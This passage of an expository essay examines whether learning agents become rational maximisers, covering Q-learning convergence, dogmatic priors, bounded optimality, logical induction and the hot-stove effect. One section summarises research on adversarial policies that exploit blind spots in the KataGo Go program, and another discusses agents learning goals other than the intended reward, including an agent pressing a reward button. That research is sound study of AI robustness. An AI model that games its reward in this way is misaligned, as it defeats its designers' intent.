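Outside causes may remove an error that an agent cannot see in itself. Krueger thought that random changes and evolution-like pressures might move AI systems across boundaries that self-improvement would not cross. The corrections would then depend on what the outside process penalises, whether or not the agent would consider it a mistake.

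## What reinforcement learning converges to

*Reinforcement learning* is an outside process of this kind. A training procedure strengthens behaviour that earns a numerical reward and weakens behaviour that doesn't, whether or not the agent could have found its own mistakes. Unlike Omohundro's account of self-repair, reinforcement learning comes with a proof that, under certain conditions, the process ends in optimal behaviour.

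At each step the agent is in some *state*, such as a position in a board game. It takes an action, receives a reward and ends up in a new state. Its *policy* is the rule by which it picks an action in each state, and the aim is to find the policy that yields the most reward in the long run. Most versions give later rewards less weight. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, for example, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if it comes two steps later. The agent doesn't know at first which states and rewards its actions lead to, and learns this by trying them.

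### Q-learning and its guarantee

Christopher Watkins proposed a method called *Q-learning* in 1989, and Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved in detail that it works. The agent keeps a table with one number, Q(x, a), for every state x and action a. The number estimates the total discounted reward from taking a in x and acting as well as possible afterwards. Suppose the agent takes action a in state x, receives reward r and arrives in state y. It then replaces Q(x, a) with

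(1 − α) Q(x, a) + α [r + γ max_b Q(y, b)].

The square brackets contain a new estimate, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action b in the new state. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the agent moves from its old estimate towards the new one.

Take the agent that drives in a circle between Palo Alto, San Francisco and Berkeley. In each city it can stay or drive on to the next. Let the reward be the change in its bank balance, so 0 for staying and −1 for driving. Suppose it starts with the mistaken estimate that driving is worth 0.5 in every city and staying is worth 0, and that α is 0.5. After its first drive, the entry for driving from Palo Alto becomes

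0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−1 + 0.9 × 0.5) = −0.025.

That is below 0, so the agent now prefers to stay in Palo Alto. The same happens to the entry for San Francisco, and the entry for Berkeley falls to −0.25. After a single loop, which cost $3, the agent stops circling without having to examine its preferences.

Watkins and Dayan proved that every entry in the table approaches its correct value, with probability 1, if these conditions hold:

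- There are finitely many states and actions. The average reward and the chance of each next state depend only on the present state and action.
- Rewards stay within fixed limits, and γ is below 1.
- The agent has a separate table entry for every state and action.
- It tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each entry, the step sizes shrink, but slowly enough that they add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. The sequence 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meets this condition.

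Step sizes with an infinite sum can overcome any bad starting estimate. Their squares must have a finite sum so that random variation in the rewards eventually averages out. Once the entries are right, the agent behaves optimally by picking the action with the highest entry.

"Optimally" here means optimally for the given reward and environment. Suppose the designer had instead given the driving agent 2 points for every arrival in a city it prefers to the last one, minus 1 point for the drive. Each drive then earns 1 point, and driving forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Q-learning converges to endless circling as reliably as it converged to staying put. Both agents maximise expected reward, and the theorem holds whether or not that reward is sensible.

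The theorem is good support for Naudé's claim that learning agents end up as expected-utility maximisers, but only in what Savage called a small world. It covers choices among the actions in the table, whereas the rationality axioms cover all possible gambles. In *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) prove that a decision-maker with consistent opinions on every possible bet acts as though it had a probability for every event. A decision-maker built for a single task may not need probabilities. To order a pizza, for example, it only needs to judge which of two companies is more likely to arrive on time, not how much more likely.

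An agent that succeeds at many tasks is under more pressure to have accurate beliefs. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that stay close to optimal across a wide family of changes to their environment. With few exceptions, an observer can work out an approximate model of the environment's causes and effects from such an agent's choices alone. An agent that performs well in all the altered environments must therefore have somewhat accurate implicit beliefs, but the theorem does not show that training produces such an agent.

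### Estimates that share parameters

Most interesting problems have too many states for a table with an entry for each one. The board game Go has roughly 10¹⁷² possible states. Designers therefore use *function approximation*, which replaces the table with a neural network or another formula that calculates an estimate for any state from a limited set of parameters. This lets the agent apply what it has learned in one state to similar states it has never seen, but correcting the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others. Watkins and Dayan already warned that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly without a look-up table.

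For example, suppose a game has two states, and a single parameter w sets the value estimates for both, at w for the first state and 2w for the second. The first state leads to the second, the second ends the game, and every reward is 0, so the correct value of w is 0. If w starts at 1, an update at the first state compares its estimate of 1 with a target of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, the discounted estimate for the second state, and raises w. Raising w also raises the estimate for the second state, so the target moves further away. With a step size of 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.08. After a hundred updates, w is about 2,200, although the agent has never received any reward. Updates at the second state would pull w back down, so the result depends on how often training visits each state.

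Practical systems often learn well with function approximation, but Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, writes that the algorithms have no general guarantee of finding the best policy once they stop using a look-up table. They are sensitive to their settings and starting points, and can settle on an inferior policy without any sign that something is wrong. An agent may therefore fail to learn from a mistake because its training procedure has stopped registering it.

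### A bad prior that experience never corrects

Real agents can also fail to keep trying every action, for instance because they stop exploring too early. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that even an agent with unlimited computing power and perfect reasoning may not explore enough.

Leike and Hutter studied AIXI, an idealised agent that no real computer could run. AIXI begins with a *prior*, which gives a nonzero probability to every environment that a computer program could simulate. It updates these probabilities by Bayes's rule as it gets evidence, and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. They constructed a "dogmatic prior" that makes the agent stick to almost any given policy. This prior gives a high probability to an environment that looks normal as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward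 ever again after the agent first departs from it.

An agent chooses each round between two slot machines. The first pays 0.3 a round on average and the second pays 0.9, and neither can pay more than 1. The agent has always played the first, and it thinks there is a five-in-six chance that playing the second even once would stop all payments for good. By its estimate, switching is worth at most 1/6 × 1, or about 0.17 a round, which is less than 0.3, so it stays with the first machine. That machine pays the same whether or not the second is dangerous, so the agent never revises its estimate and forever earns an average of 0.6 a round less than it could.

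This is worse than the case of the agent that was certain 51 is prime. No evidence could have changed that agent's mind, but the slot-machine player assigns the truth a decent probability and would change its mind after one pull of the other lever. It never pulls that lever because, given its beliefs, doing so would be a mistake. It also makes no preference error, so it has reached the end point Naudé predicts while still holding a costly false belief.

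The dogmatic prior is contrived, and Leike and Hutter call the construction behind it unnatural. They also describe cases in which the problem disappears. An agent that cares only about the next round cannot be deterred by a threat to later ones. If no action can do permanent damage and the agent is patient enough, Bayesian learning leads to optimal behaviour in the simpler kind of environment that Q-learning assumes. But the problem extends beyond AIXI to Bayesian reinforcement learners generally, if their priors can be weighted freely. Leike (2016) later adapted the proof to further classes of environment in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*.

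Forcing the agent to explore more would fix the slot-machine case. Leike and Hutter discuss an agent that does this and whose average performance approaches the best available from whatever situation it ends up in. But it must take actions that it calculates are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet the standard by falling into a trap where no action leads to a good outcome, because performing badly is then the best it can do. Q-learning's condition that the agent try every action infinitely often also requires dangerous actions outside a simulator, where a car cannot keep driving off a cliff.

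### Mistakes in rare situations

Many modern systems adjust the policy directly instead of reading it off a table of values. Write π(a|s) for the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, θ for the policy's parameters, and J for the average reward per step. The *policy gradient*, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises J fastest, is

∇J(θ) = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a Q(s, a) ∇π(a|s).

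Here Q(s, a) measures how well the agent does after taking action a in state s under the current policy, and d(s) is the share of the agent's time spent in state s. Training repeatedly moves θ a small step in this direction. Because d(s) multiplies the contribution of state s to each step, the pressure to correct a mistake in s is proportional to how often the agent visits s.

Suppose a state has a right action and a wrong one, the right one is worth 1 unit more, and the agent picks each half the time. A single parameter, used in no other state, sets the probability of the right action through a sigmoid function. The gradient for that parameter is d(s) × ½ × ½ × 1, where d(s) is the fraction of time the agent spends in the state. The gradient is 0.025 for a state the agent is in a tenth of the time, and 0.00000000025, or 100 million times smaller, for a state it visits once in a billion steps.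 If training took an hour to fix the common mistake, it would need more than 11,000 years to fix the rare one.

A mistake might be rare but disastrous. If the wrong action reduces reward by a million units instead of one, the gradient is a million times larger, and in theory the correction is no longer negligible. But the training procedure estimates the gradient from what the agent experiences, and in a run of 100 million steps there is only about a 10% chance that the agent will meet the situation even once. In the other 90% of runs, it gets no correction, however bad the mistake would be.

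The calculation assumes that the rare state has its own parameter. In a neural network, the rare state shares parameters with common states, so training on the common states may correct the mistake in the rare state or cause it. Either way, the agent's behavior in the rare state depends mostly on rewards it received in other states. A mistake there hardly affects the average score, but an opponent who discovers it can make the rare state come up in every game.

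### Blind spots in superhuman game programs

Go programs were a good test of what reinforcement learning converges to, because they train by playing against themselves, and self-play should penalise any weakness that an opponent could exploit. An idealised version of self-play provably converges to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs solely to beat KataGo, which was then the strongest publicly available Go program and well beyond the best human players.

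Wang and colleagues' first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, which means KataGo chose each move directly from its network's output without looking ahead. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

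So they trained a second adversary against the patched program, using about 14% of KataGo's training computation. This one got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo examining 4,096 positions before each move, a setting at which Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo is much stronger than any human. KataGo did better when it searched more, but even at 10 million positions a move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware, it lost 72% of 50 games.

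The adversary was a poor Go player, and human amateurs beat it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before it lost the ring. This is a belief error that a human player would avoid. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot the enormous advantage of nine extra stones at the start.

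KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the trick was already under way, which raised d(s) in the policy gradient for the neglected states. The existing adversary then lost all 50 games against one of the retrained networks. But after further training, it used a slightly different version of the trick to win 47% of 400 games against that network, which was searching 4,096 positions a move. Each gain in win rate took more computation than before, and Wang and colleagues thought that giving KataGo much more training of this sort might eventually make the computation needed to exploit it impractical.

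Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, tried three kinds of defence, one of which replaced KataGo's type of neural network with another. They chose Go because it should be an easy case. Go programs are much better than people, and playing well against strong opponents should not conflict with playing safely against strange ones. Even so, an adversary retrained with 8% of the computation spent on the defence beat a defended program by slightly varying its old strategy. Later research has looked for ways to find such weaknesses with less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method that searches for situations in which a game-playing agent fails, and that works without training an opponent and regardless of how the agent is built.

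These results concern game programs of the early 2020s that did not learn during play, and they don't give an error rate for other kinds of AI. More learning made KataGo less exploitable but did not bring it close to being unexploitable, even though Go has clear rules, a perfectly specified reward and an unlimited supply of practice games. Writers on convergent rationality tend not to distinguish between becoming less exploitable and becoming nearly unexploitable.

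The chess program Leela Chess Zero has a different fault. It gives inconsistent ratings to some equivalent positions, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri et al., 2023) tested it for errors that a person could recognise without being able to play at its level. One test rotated and reflected 200,000 generated positions without pawns or castling, which should leave the rating the same because it makes no difference to the game. Another took 400,000 positions from a database of games and compared ratings before and after changes such as a forced move, where the player has only one legal option.

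Suppose a chess program rates a position at 0.6 and its mirror image at 0.2. A bookmaker could sell it a bet on the first for 0.6 and buy the same bet on the second from it for 0.2. With perfect play the two bets must pay the same, so the bookmaker keeps 0.4 whatever happens, which is a Dutch book. But nobody bets against the program's ratings in training. The inconsistency lowers its reward only if it leads to a worse move that loses a game, and many inconsistencies won't. Designers can correct this particular one by hand. KataGo, for example, partly corrects it by averaging its network's move suggestions over the symmetries of the board.

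### Which preferences a reward can express

So far the reward has been taken as given, but a designer must first turn a goal into a reward, and not every goal allows this. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact conditions a goal must meet for this to hold.

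They treat a goal as a set of preferences between gambles whose outcomes are whole histories, meaning everything the agent observes and does from start to finish. If the preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, each history h has a utility u(h). The reward for a step could then simply be the change in utility that the step brings. To calculate it, however, the agent or its trainer might have to remember everything that has happened so far, and reinforcement learning normally uses rewards that depend only on the latest step. For that, Bowling and colleagues show, the preferences must also satisfy a fifth axiom. All five hold if and only if there are a reward r and a discount γ such that

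u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

for every step t and every history h that might come after it. The fifth axiom says roughly that putting the same step in front of two histories leaves the preference between them as it was, apart from shrinking it by the factor γ(t). The discount may differ from one step to another.

Some ordinary goals fail these tests. Suppose a taxi firm wants to earn as much as possible while keeping its expected energy use within a budget. Plan A earns $10 and uses exactly the budget, plan B earns $30 and uses one unit more, and plan C earns nothing and uses one unit less. The firm prefers A to B, because B breaks the budget. Now suppose the firm still chooses between A and B, but a coin toss decides whether it carries out its choice or C. Choosing B gives expected earnings of $15 and expected energy use exactly on budget, while choosing A gives expected earnings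 of only $5, so the firm now prefers B. This violates independence, so no reward can express the goal. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example, and another in which such a limit violates continuity.

Aversion to variation can violate the fifth axiom. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses to receive another 0 or 1. If its designer dislikes variation in the total enough, the best policy is to choose whichever number it did not get the first time, so that the total is always 1. A reward that depends only on the latest step can't produce this policy, because the right choice depends on the step before. Including the first number in the description of the state easily fixes the problem in this case.

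Someone with the Allais preferences, or the woman with no preference between the egg and the album, could not write a reward that captures their preferences over the outcomes as usually described. The designer has to settle such conflicts and gaps before training, for example by rewarding only average winnings in the Allais case. Bowling and colleagues also distinguish the goal from the behaviour that emerges in pursuit of it, so even a perfectly consistent reward does not guarantee a consistent agent.

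### Whether the agent comes to want the reward

Researchers disagree about whether training an agent on a reward makes maximising that reward the agent's own goal.

One reason to think that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers is the convergence theorem, since an agent that meets its conditions ends up with the policy that earns the most reward. The way training corrects agents also suggests this. Suppose an agent wants something that usually goes along with reward, such as collecting coins in a video game. Whenever pursuing coins earns it less reward than it could have got, training changes it. These corrections stop only when the agent acts as if it wanted the reward itself. David Silver and colleagues propose a broader hypothesis, that "reward is enough", which holds that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward.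 Bowling and colleagues distinguish this hypothesis from Sutton's.

The opposing case starts from the fact that reward is a number the training procedure uses to adjust the agent's parameters. The agent need not observe it or have any concept of it. Suppose the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. An agent that wants coins, an agent that wants to go right and an agent that wants reward all behave identically and earn the same score, so training on that score can't distinguish between them. If a designer then moves the coin, they will behave differently. Levine writes that agents trained by reinforcement learning often do not adopt the reward as their goal, especially in situations unlike those in training. He cites a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, and experiments by Langosco and colleagues in which agents learned a different goal from the intended one.

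The two sides disagree partly about which conditions apply. Suppose the video game also had a button that gave 10 points per press, while a coin gave 1. A Q-learner with a look-up table would eventually press the button, because it tries everything, and would then keep pressing it. The first side is right about how an agent will behave if it comes across every way of getting reward during training. But an agent that has learned to go for coins, and has never pressed the button, has had no training that favours pressing it. It might still press the button if it understood how its training works and cared about the score, but training on coins alone doesn't determine whether it cares. The second side therefore has the better case for agents that explore only a small part of a large world. Krueger's observation that sorting programs did not tamper with their own tests is weak evidence for the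 same conclusion.

How biased the agent is depends a lot on who is right. If its goal is the reward, that goal satisfies the axioms, and its remaining errors are mistakes about how to pursue it. If it has instead learned a collection of habits that earned reward in training, those habits need not be consistent with each other. Such an agent might go for coins in one kind of level and to the right in another, and score perfectly in both. In a level that mixes the two, its choices could form a cycle, which training would never have penalised.

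## What limited computation leaves out of reach

Even if training gave an agent a single consistent goal and an accurate model of its surroundings, the agent would still need time to work out which action serves the goal best. Levine sees the expected-utility picture's assumption of unlimited computation as a serious drawback.

### Problems too large to solve exactly

An ideal agent revises its beliefs by Bayes's rule. To do this exactly, it has to multiply the probability of each possible state of the world by the probability of the new evidence in that state, then add up the results. Suppose a medical program tracks 100 yes-or-no facts about a patient. These can combine in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer that processed a billion billion combinations a second would need about 40,000 years for one update. A computer 1,000 times faster could handle only ten more facts in the same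 time, because each extra fact doubles the number of combinations.

If the 100 facts are unrelated, the program can update each one separately, which is trivial. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, write that exact Bayesian reasoning is feasible only in small or highly structured environments. Computer scientists call a problem *intractable* if no practical method solves every case as the cases get larger, even if many cases are easy.

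Choosing an action can be just as hard, even for an agent that knows everything relevant about the world. In the travelling salesman problem, a driver who knows all the distances has to find the shortest round trip through a list of towns. Twenty towns allow about 6 × 10¹⁶ different trips. Some methods avoid checking every trip and can often solve much larger cases. But with every known method, the time needed for the worst cases grows exponentially with the number of towns, and most computer scientists believe that no method can avoid this. For the same reason, it can be hard for an agent to work out what it prefers. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes someone who prefers road networks that have a round trip below a certain cost. Working out which of two networks this person prefers would often take a great deal of computation.

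The ideal agent must also know every logical consequence of its beliefs. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the 87,653rd digit of π. If that digit is a 7, then "the digit is a 7" follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. By the laws of probability, a conclusion is at least as probable as whatever it follows from, so the ideal agent must be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. Giving each of the ten digits a 10% chance seems sensible for someone who hasn't done the calculation, but it breaks the laws of probability.

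That person is also open to a Dutch book. A bookmaker who has calculated that the digit is a 7 can buy a ticket from them for 10 cents that pays $1 if it is a 7. They are certain to lose 90 cents, because the digit could not have been anything else. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, note that a bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. Making the two probabilities add up to 100% would protect the agent betting on rain, but not this person. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) concludes more generally that nobody should expect probabilities calculated with limited resources to obey the laws of probability.

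Some of these problems would remain even with unlimited computing power. Oesterheld and colleagues describe an offer with two options. The first pays 0.5. The second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option in this situation, and 0 otherwise. Suppose an agent never chooses at random, always takes the option it knows pays more, and knows every logical fact, including what its own program will choose. If it knows it will choose the first option, then the second pays 1, so it takes the second. If it knows it will choose the second, then the second pays 0, so it takes the first. Either way its choice contradicts what it knows, so no such agent can exist. The offer is artificial, but Oesterheld and colleagues see the same ingredients whenever rational agents have to predict each other.

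### The best program for a given machine

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) proposes a standard that real machines can meet. The standard is the best program rather than the best action. V(l, M, E) is the average utility that results when machine M runs program l in a range of environments E. The *bounded-optimal* program is the one with the highest V(l, M, E) among all the programs that M can run.

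In chess, for example, a program that searches every line to the end of the game would choose the right move, but Russell and Subramanian say it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long, so it would lose tournament games on time. Some other program that fits on the same computer has the best average score against a given set of opponents, although many of its moves are not the best.

Working out how much thought each decision deserves also takes an agent time, and Russell and Subramanian observe that this calculation is often harder than the original decision. Judging whole programs avoids this problem, because any time a program spends deciding what to think about already counts against its score.

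They apply the idea to a machine that has to read the handwritten postcode on a letter before the next letter arrives. Suppose the machine has three ways of reading a postcode, with these speeds and accuracies, which come from another of their examples:

| Method | Time needed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 2 seconds | 20% |
| Medium | 5 seconds | 50% |
| Slow | 7 seconds | 70% |

The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds. When it does, the machine has to use the best answer it has finished. The slow method finishes in time for 30% of letters, so it sorts 0.3 × 70% = 21% of all letters correctly. The medium method finishes in time for half of them and sorts 25% of all letters correctly. Running the quick method and then the medium one also gives 25%. No other sequence does better, so adding the slow method, the most accurate of the three, doesn't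 improve the best program for this machine.

On a machine twice as fast, the medium method by itself sorts 37.5% correctly and the slow method 45.5%. That is now the best possible result, so the program should rely on the slow method instead. But even at 100 times the original speed, the slow method sorts only 69.5% correctly, compared with the 70% it would sort if it took no time.

Russell and Subramanian also simulated a sorter that could choose among 40 neural networks with different running times. At the best rate of letters, a well-chosen sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network, without extra computing power. So a good program for a limited machine may keep crude answers ready in case it has no time for better ones.

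Learning can bring an agent close to this standard. Suppose a learning procedure finds, for each running time, a rule whose accuracy is within ε of the best possible, and estimates each rule's accuracy to within δ. Russell and Subramanian prove that a program assembled from these rules falls short of the bounded-optimal program by at most ε + 2δ. If both errors are one percentage point, the shortfall is at most three points. This supports the idea that learning removes errors, but the agent only approaches the best its machine can do, which is 25% for the original sorter.

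The proof assumes that something outside the agent does the learning. Russell and Subramanian think there may be no stable best configuration for an agent that learns as it acts and whose program is too small for its environment. The agent would have to keep rewriting its program as it became obsolete. Finding the best program can also be intractable, and Oesterheld and colleagues note that bounded-optimal agents are hard to design in general.

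### Biases as economical shortcuts

Psychologists have applied a similar idea to people. According to *resource rationality*, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in 2020, behaviour that looks irrational is often the best use of limited computation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention several biases that researchers have explained this way. Habits, for example, let people act without planning when time is short, and people may share false information because they are conserving attention. The tendency to overrate extreme events may come from a sensible way of choosing which possibilities to imagine.

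Suppose a gamble gains 5 units 99% of the time and loses 1,000 units otherwise, so that it loses about 5 units on average. Someone who judges it by imagining ten outcomes at random has a 90% chance of never thinking of the loss, and will then accept. Someone who always thinks of the worst outcome will rightly refuse, but may come away believing the loss is likelier than it is. They would also refuse if the chance of the loss were only one in 1,000, even though the gamble would then gain about 4 units on average. Their habit causes belief errors and sometimes bad choices, but it may still be the better one for a person who has time to imagine only ten outcomes.

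This kind of explanation doesn't obviously fit every bias. The Allais choices, for example, involve only simple arithmetic.

### An agent that pays to change its habits

A simple model shows how habits and costs can combine to produce errors. Suppose an agent takes each action a with a prior probability P₀(a), which represents its habits. It can switch to new probabilities P(a), but the further it moves from its habits, the more it pays. The model measures the distance by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, Σ P(a) log[P(a)/P₀(a)], which is 0 if the agent keeps its habits and positive if it changes them. If U(a) is the utility of action a and c is the cost per unit of divergence, the agent maximises

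Σ P(a) U(a) − c Σ P(a) log[P(a)/P₀(a)].

To find the best probabilities, define

P*(a) = P₀(a) exp(U(a)/c) / Z,

where Z is the sum of P₀(a) exp(U(a)/c) over all the actions, so that the probabilities P*(a) add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

U(a) = c log[P*(a)/P₀(a)] + c log Z.

Putting this in place of U(a) turns the agent's objective into

c log Z − c Σ P(a) log[P(a)/P*(a)].

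The first term doesn't depend on the agent's choice. The sum in the second term is the divergence of P from P*, which is never negative and is 0 only when P equals P*. The agent therefore does best by choosing P*, where each action's probability is proportional to its prior probability times exp(utility / cost).

With equal priors, this is the formula AI researchers most often use to model noisy human choices. Language model training also uses a version with unequal priors. The formula applies to beliefs as well as actions. It becomes Bayes's rule if the "actions" are hypotheses, the cost parameter is 1, and the utility of each hypothesis is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the evidence.

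Suppose the better of two actions has a utility of 1 and a prior probability of 0.1, and the worse has a utility of 0 and a prior probability of 0.9. With a computation penalty of 1, the better action has a weight of 0.1 × e ≈ 0.27 and the worse a weight of 0.9, so the agent chooses the better action about 23% of the time. If the penalty falls to 0.2, the better action's weight rises to 0.1 × e⁵ ≈ 14.8, and the agent chooses it about 94% of the time.

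Choosing the worse action 77% of the time can be the best policy. With a penalty weight of 1, always taking the better action would gain the agent 1 unit of utility but incur a penalty of log 10 ≈ 2.3, a net loss of 1.3. Keeping its old habits would earn it 0.1, while choosing the better action 23% of the time earns about 0.16 after the penalty. The agent makes fewer errors as the penalty weight falls, but it still makes some at any weight above zero. If an action has a prior probability of exactly 0, the agent never takes it at any positive weight, however good the action is.

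Practice can improve an agent's choices as much as lowering the penalty on computation. Suppose the agent starts each round with the choice probabilities it reached in the last one. With a penalty of 1, each round multiplies the odds of the better action by e. After five rounds, the agent chooses that action 94% of the time, the same as after one round with a penalty of 0.2. But this helps only with choices that recur. In an unfamiliar situation, the agent has to start from the habits it already has.

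### When any error counts as economical

Under resource rationality, almost any error can look rational if the analyst can freely choose the penalty for effort. If someone picks an option worth 2 over one worth 3, the analyst can say that the effort of finding the better option would have outweighed the extra 1 unit of value. In the example above, any frequency between 10% and 100% corresponds to some penalty, so seeing an agent choose the better action 23% of the time does nothing to confirm the model. Contrived utility functions raise the same problem.

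To avoid this, a researcher can estimate the cost from one set of choices and use it to predict another. With a cost of 1, an agent whose better action had a utility of 2 instead of 1 should choose it 45% of the time. If the agent chose it 90% of the time, the model would be wrong, at least with that cost. Researchers can also change the resource itself. A bias caused by a shortage of time should shrink when people have longer to think, and one caused by difficult arithmetic should shrink when they have a calculator. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend using resource rationality this way, as a source of hypotheses about errors that researchers then test. If a bias survives such tests, limited resources may not explain it.

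### What theory offers to limited reasoners

Two more recent theories describe good reasoning for an agent that keeps learning but never has enough computing power.

*Logical induction* is a standard that relaxes the demand that a reasoner be immune to every Dutch book. Garrabrant and colleagues treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. Each day, a slow but reliable process proves more theorems, the reasoner sets its prices, and traders buy and sell at those prices. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount. A strategy is polynomial-time if the time a computer needs to work it out on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A reasoner can still meet this standard after losing 90 cents once to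 the bookmaker who knows one digit of π.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet this standard and that a logical inductor has many good properties in the long run:

- The price of every statement settles down. If it kept swinging, a trader could buy low and sell high forever.
- The prices it settles on obey the laws of probability.
- The reasoner learns to give a 10% chance to the claim that a remote digit of π is a 7, if there is no quick way to predict such digits.
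- It never becomes completely certain of a statement that cannot be proved.

But the theory guarantees very little about any particular day. If someone replaced a logical inductor's prices for the first million days with nonsense, it would still count as a logical inductor, because each trader could make only a limited profit on those days. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm wastes computing power and has weak guarantees on how fast it converges. The algorithm also doesn't select which questions to work on. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* adds that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner will need for a given task.

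Oesterheld and colleagues developed a theory of *bounded inductive rationality*, which covers choices as well as beliefs. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a sure reward and a bet on a binary digit far into the expansion of π, which pays 1 if the digit is 1 and nothing otherwise. When the sure reward is 0.6, standard Bayesian theory recommends calculating the digit, but the agent can't do that, so the sensible choice is to take the sure reward.

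In the theory, the agent considers a set of *hypotheses*, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent has to meet two conditions:

- In the long run, its rewards are on average at least as high as it estimated.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps testing it by following its advice. It can go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall further and further short of the promises.

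One hypothesis always recommends the sure reward and promises exactly that amount. The sure reward always pays what was promised, so the agent must eventually expect at least that much. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises slightly less than 0.5. Over many tests the bet pays 0.5 on average, so the agent must eventually expect about 0.5 or more. To earn as much as it expects, the agent has to take the bet when the sure reward is below 0.5 and the sure reward when it is above 0.5, which it can do without calculating the digits.

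Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if an agent can easily verify that one option always has a payoff of at least some minimum, the agent's average reward will eventually be at least that minimum. In the self-referential offer described earlier, the agent learns to take the sure 0.5 almost every time.

These guarantees also apply only in the limit. The agent may still choose badly on its thousandth decision, and its total loss can grow without limit. For example, if it has lost √T units after T decisions, it has lost 1,000 units after a million decisions and will keep losing more. It still meets the standard because its average loss, by then 0.001 units per decision, approaches zero. The theory also defines a good choice by the reward from the current decision alone, so a test that ruined the agent's future options would not count as a mistake.

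Under mild conditions, an agent that considers every hypothesis computable within a certain time limit must itself exceed that limit. A limited agent therefore cannot consider every strategy that is as complex as itself. Oesterheld and colleagues also write that no theory could specify, for every problem, how an agent should best use, say, ten hours of computing time.

### How more computation changes the comparison with people

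Naudé reasonably expects machines to face fewer computational limits than people, and having fewer limits does give machines an advantage on many problems. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that dividing 1 by 17 is hard for most people and trivial for a computer. A person who guesses the answer saves some effort, but a computer would save almost nothing, so a computer that had learned to guess from people would do better to calculate the answer instead.

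The machine still needs shortcuts on larger problems. The sorter that runs twice as fast should rely on a different method, but it still has to act on imperfect readings. The medical program that runs 1,000 times faster can track 110 facts exactly instead of 100, and has to approximate when there are more. People are also likely to give a more powerful machine harder problems, including some they can't solve themselves. When it competes, it has to predict rivals whose computing power may be growing as fast as its own. A machine could therefore make fewer errors than people on every problem both can attempt, and still depend on fallible heuristics for much of its work.

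## Errors that learning itself produces

An agent can also acquire errors by learning. It may start with no opinion about an option, process its experience sensibly, and still end up with a false belief or a habit that reduces its reward. Naudé argues that AI agents unlearn their biases, but he does not consider the errors that learning adds.

### The hot-stove effect

Someone who burns a hand on a hot stove may avoid all stoves and so never learn that a cold one is harmless. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the *hot-stove effect*. They show that a learner who repeats whatever has succeeded becomes biased against options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky and novel ones.

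Suppose an agent chooses each round between a safe option that always pays 0.5 and a risky one that pays 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing. The risky option is better because it pays 0.6 on average. The agent knows what the safe option pays. It tries the risky one once, then always chooses the option with the higher average payoff so far. There is a 40% chance that the first try pays nothing. The risky option's average is then 0, so the agent never tries it again.

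Even if the first try succeeds, the agent will leave as soon as its failures outnumber its successes. Call the chance that this ever happens q. Either the first try fails, or it succeeds and the agent later loses its lead of one and then falls behind, and each of those steps has probability q. So

q = 0.4 + 0.6q².

The solutions are 1 and 2/3, and the smaller one applies when successes are more likely than failures. Two-thirds of these agents therefore end up permanently with the worse option.

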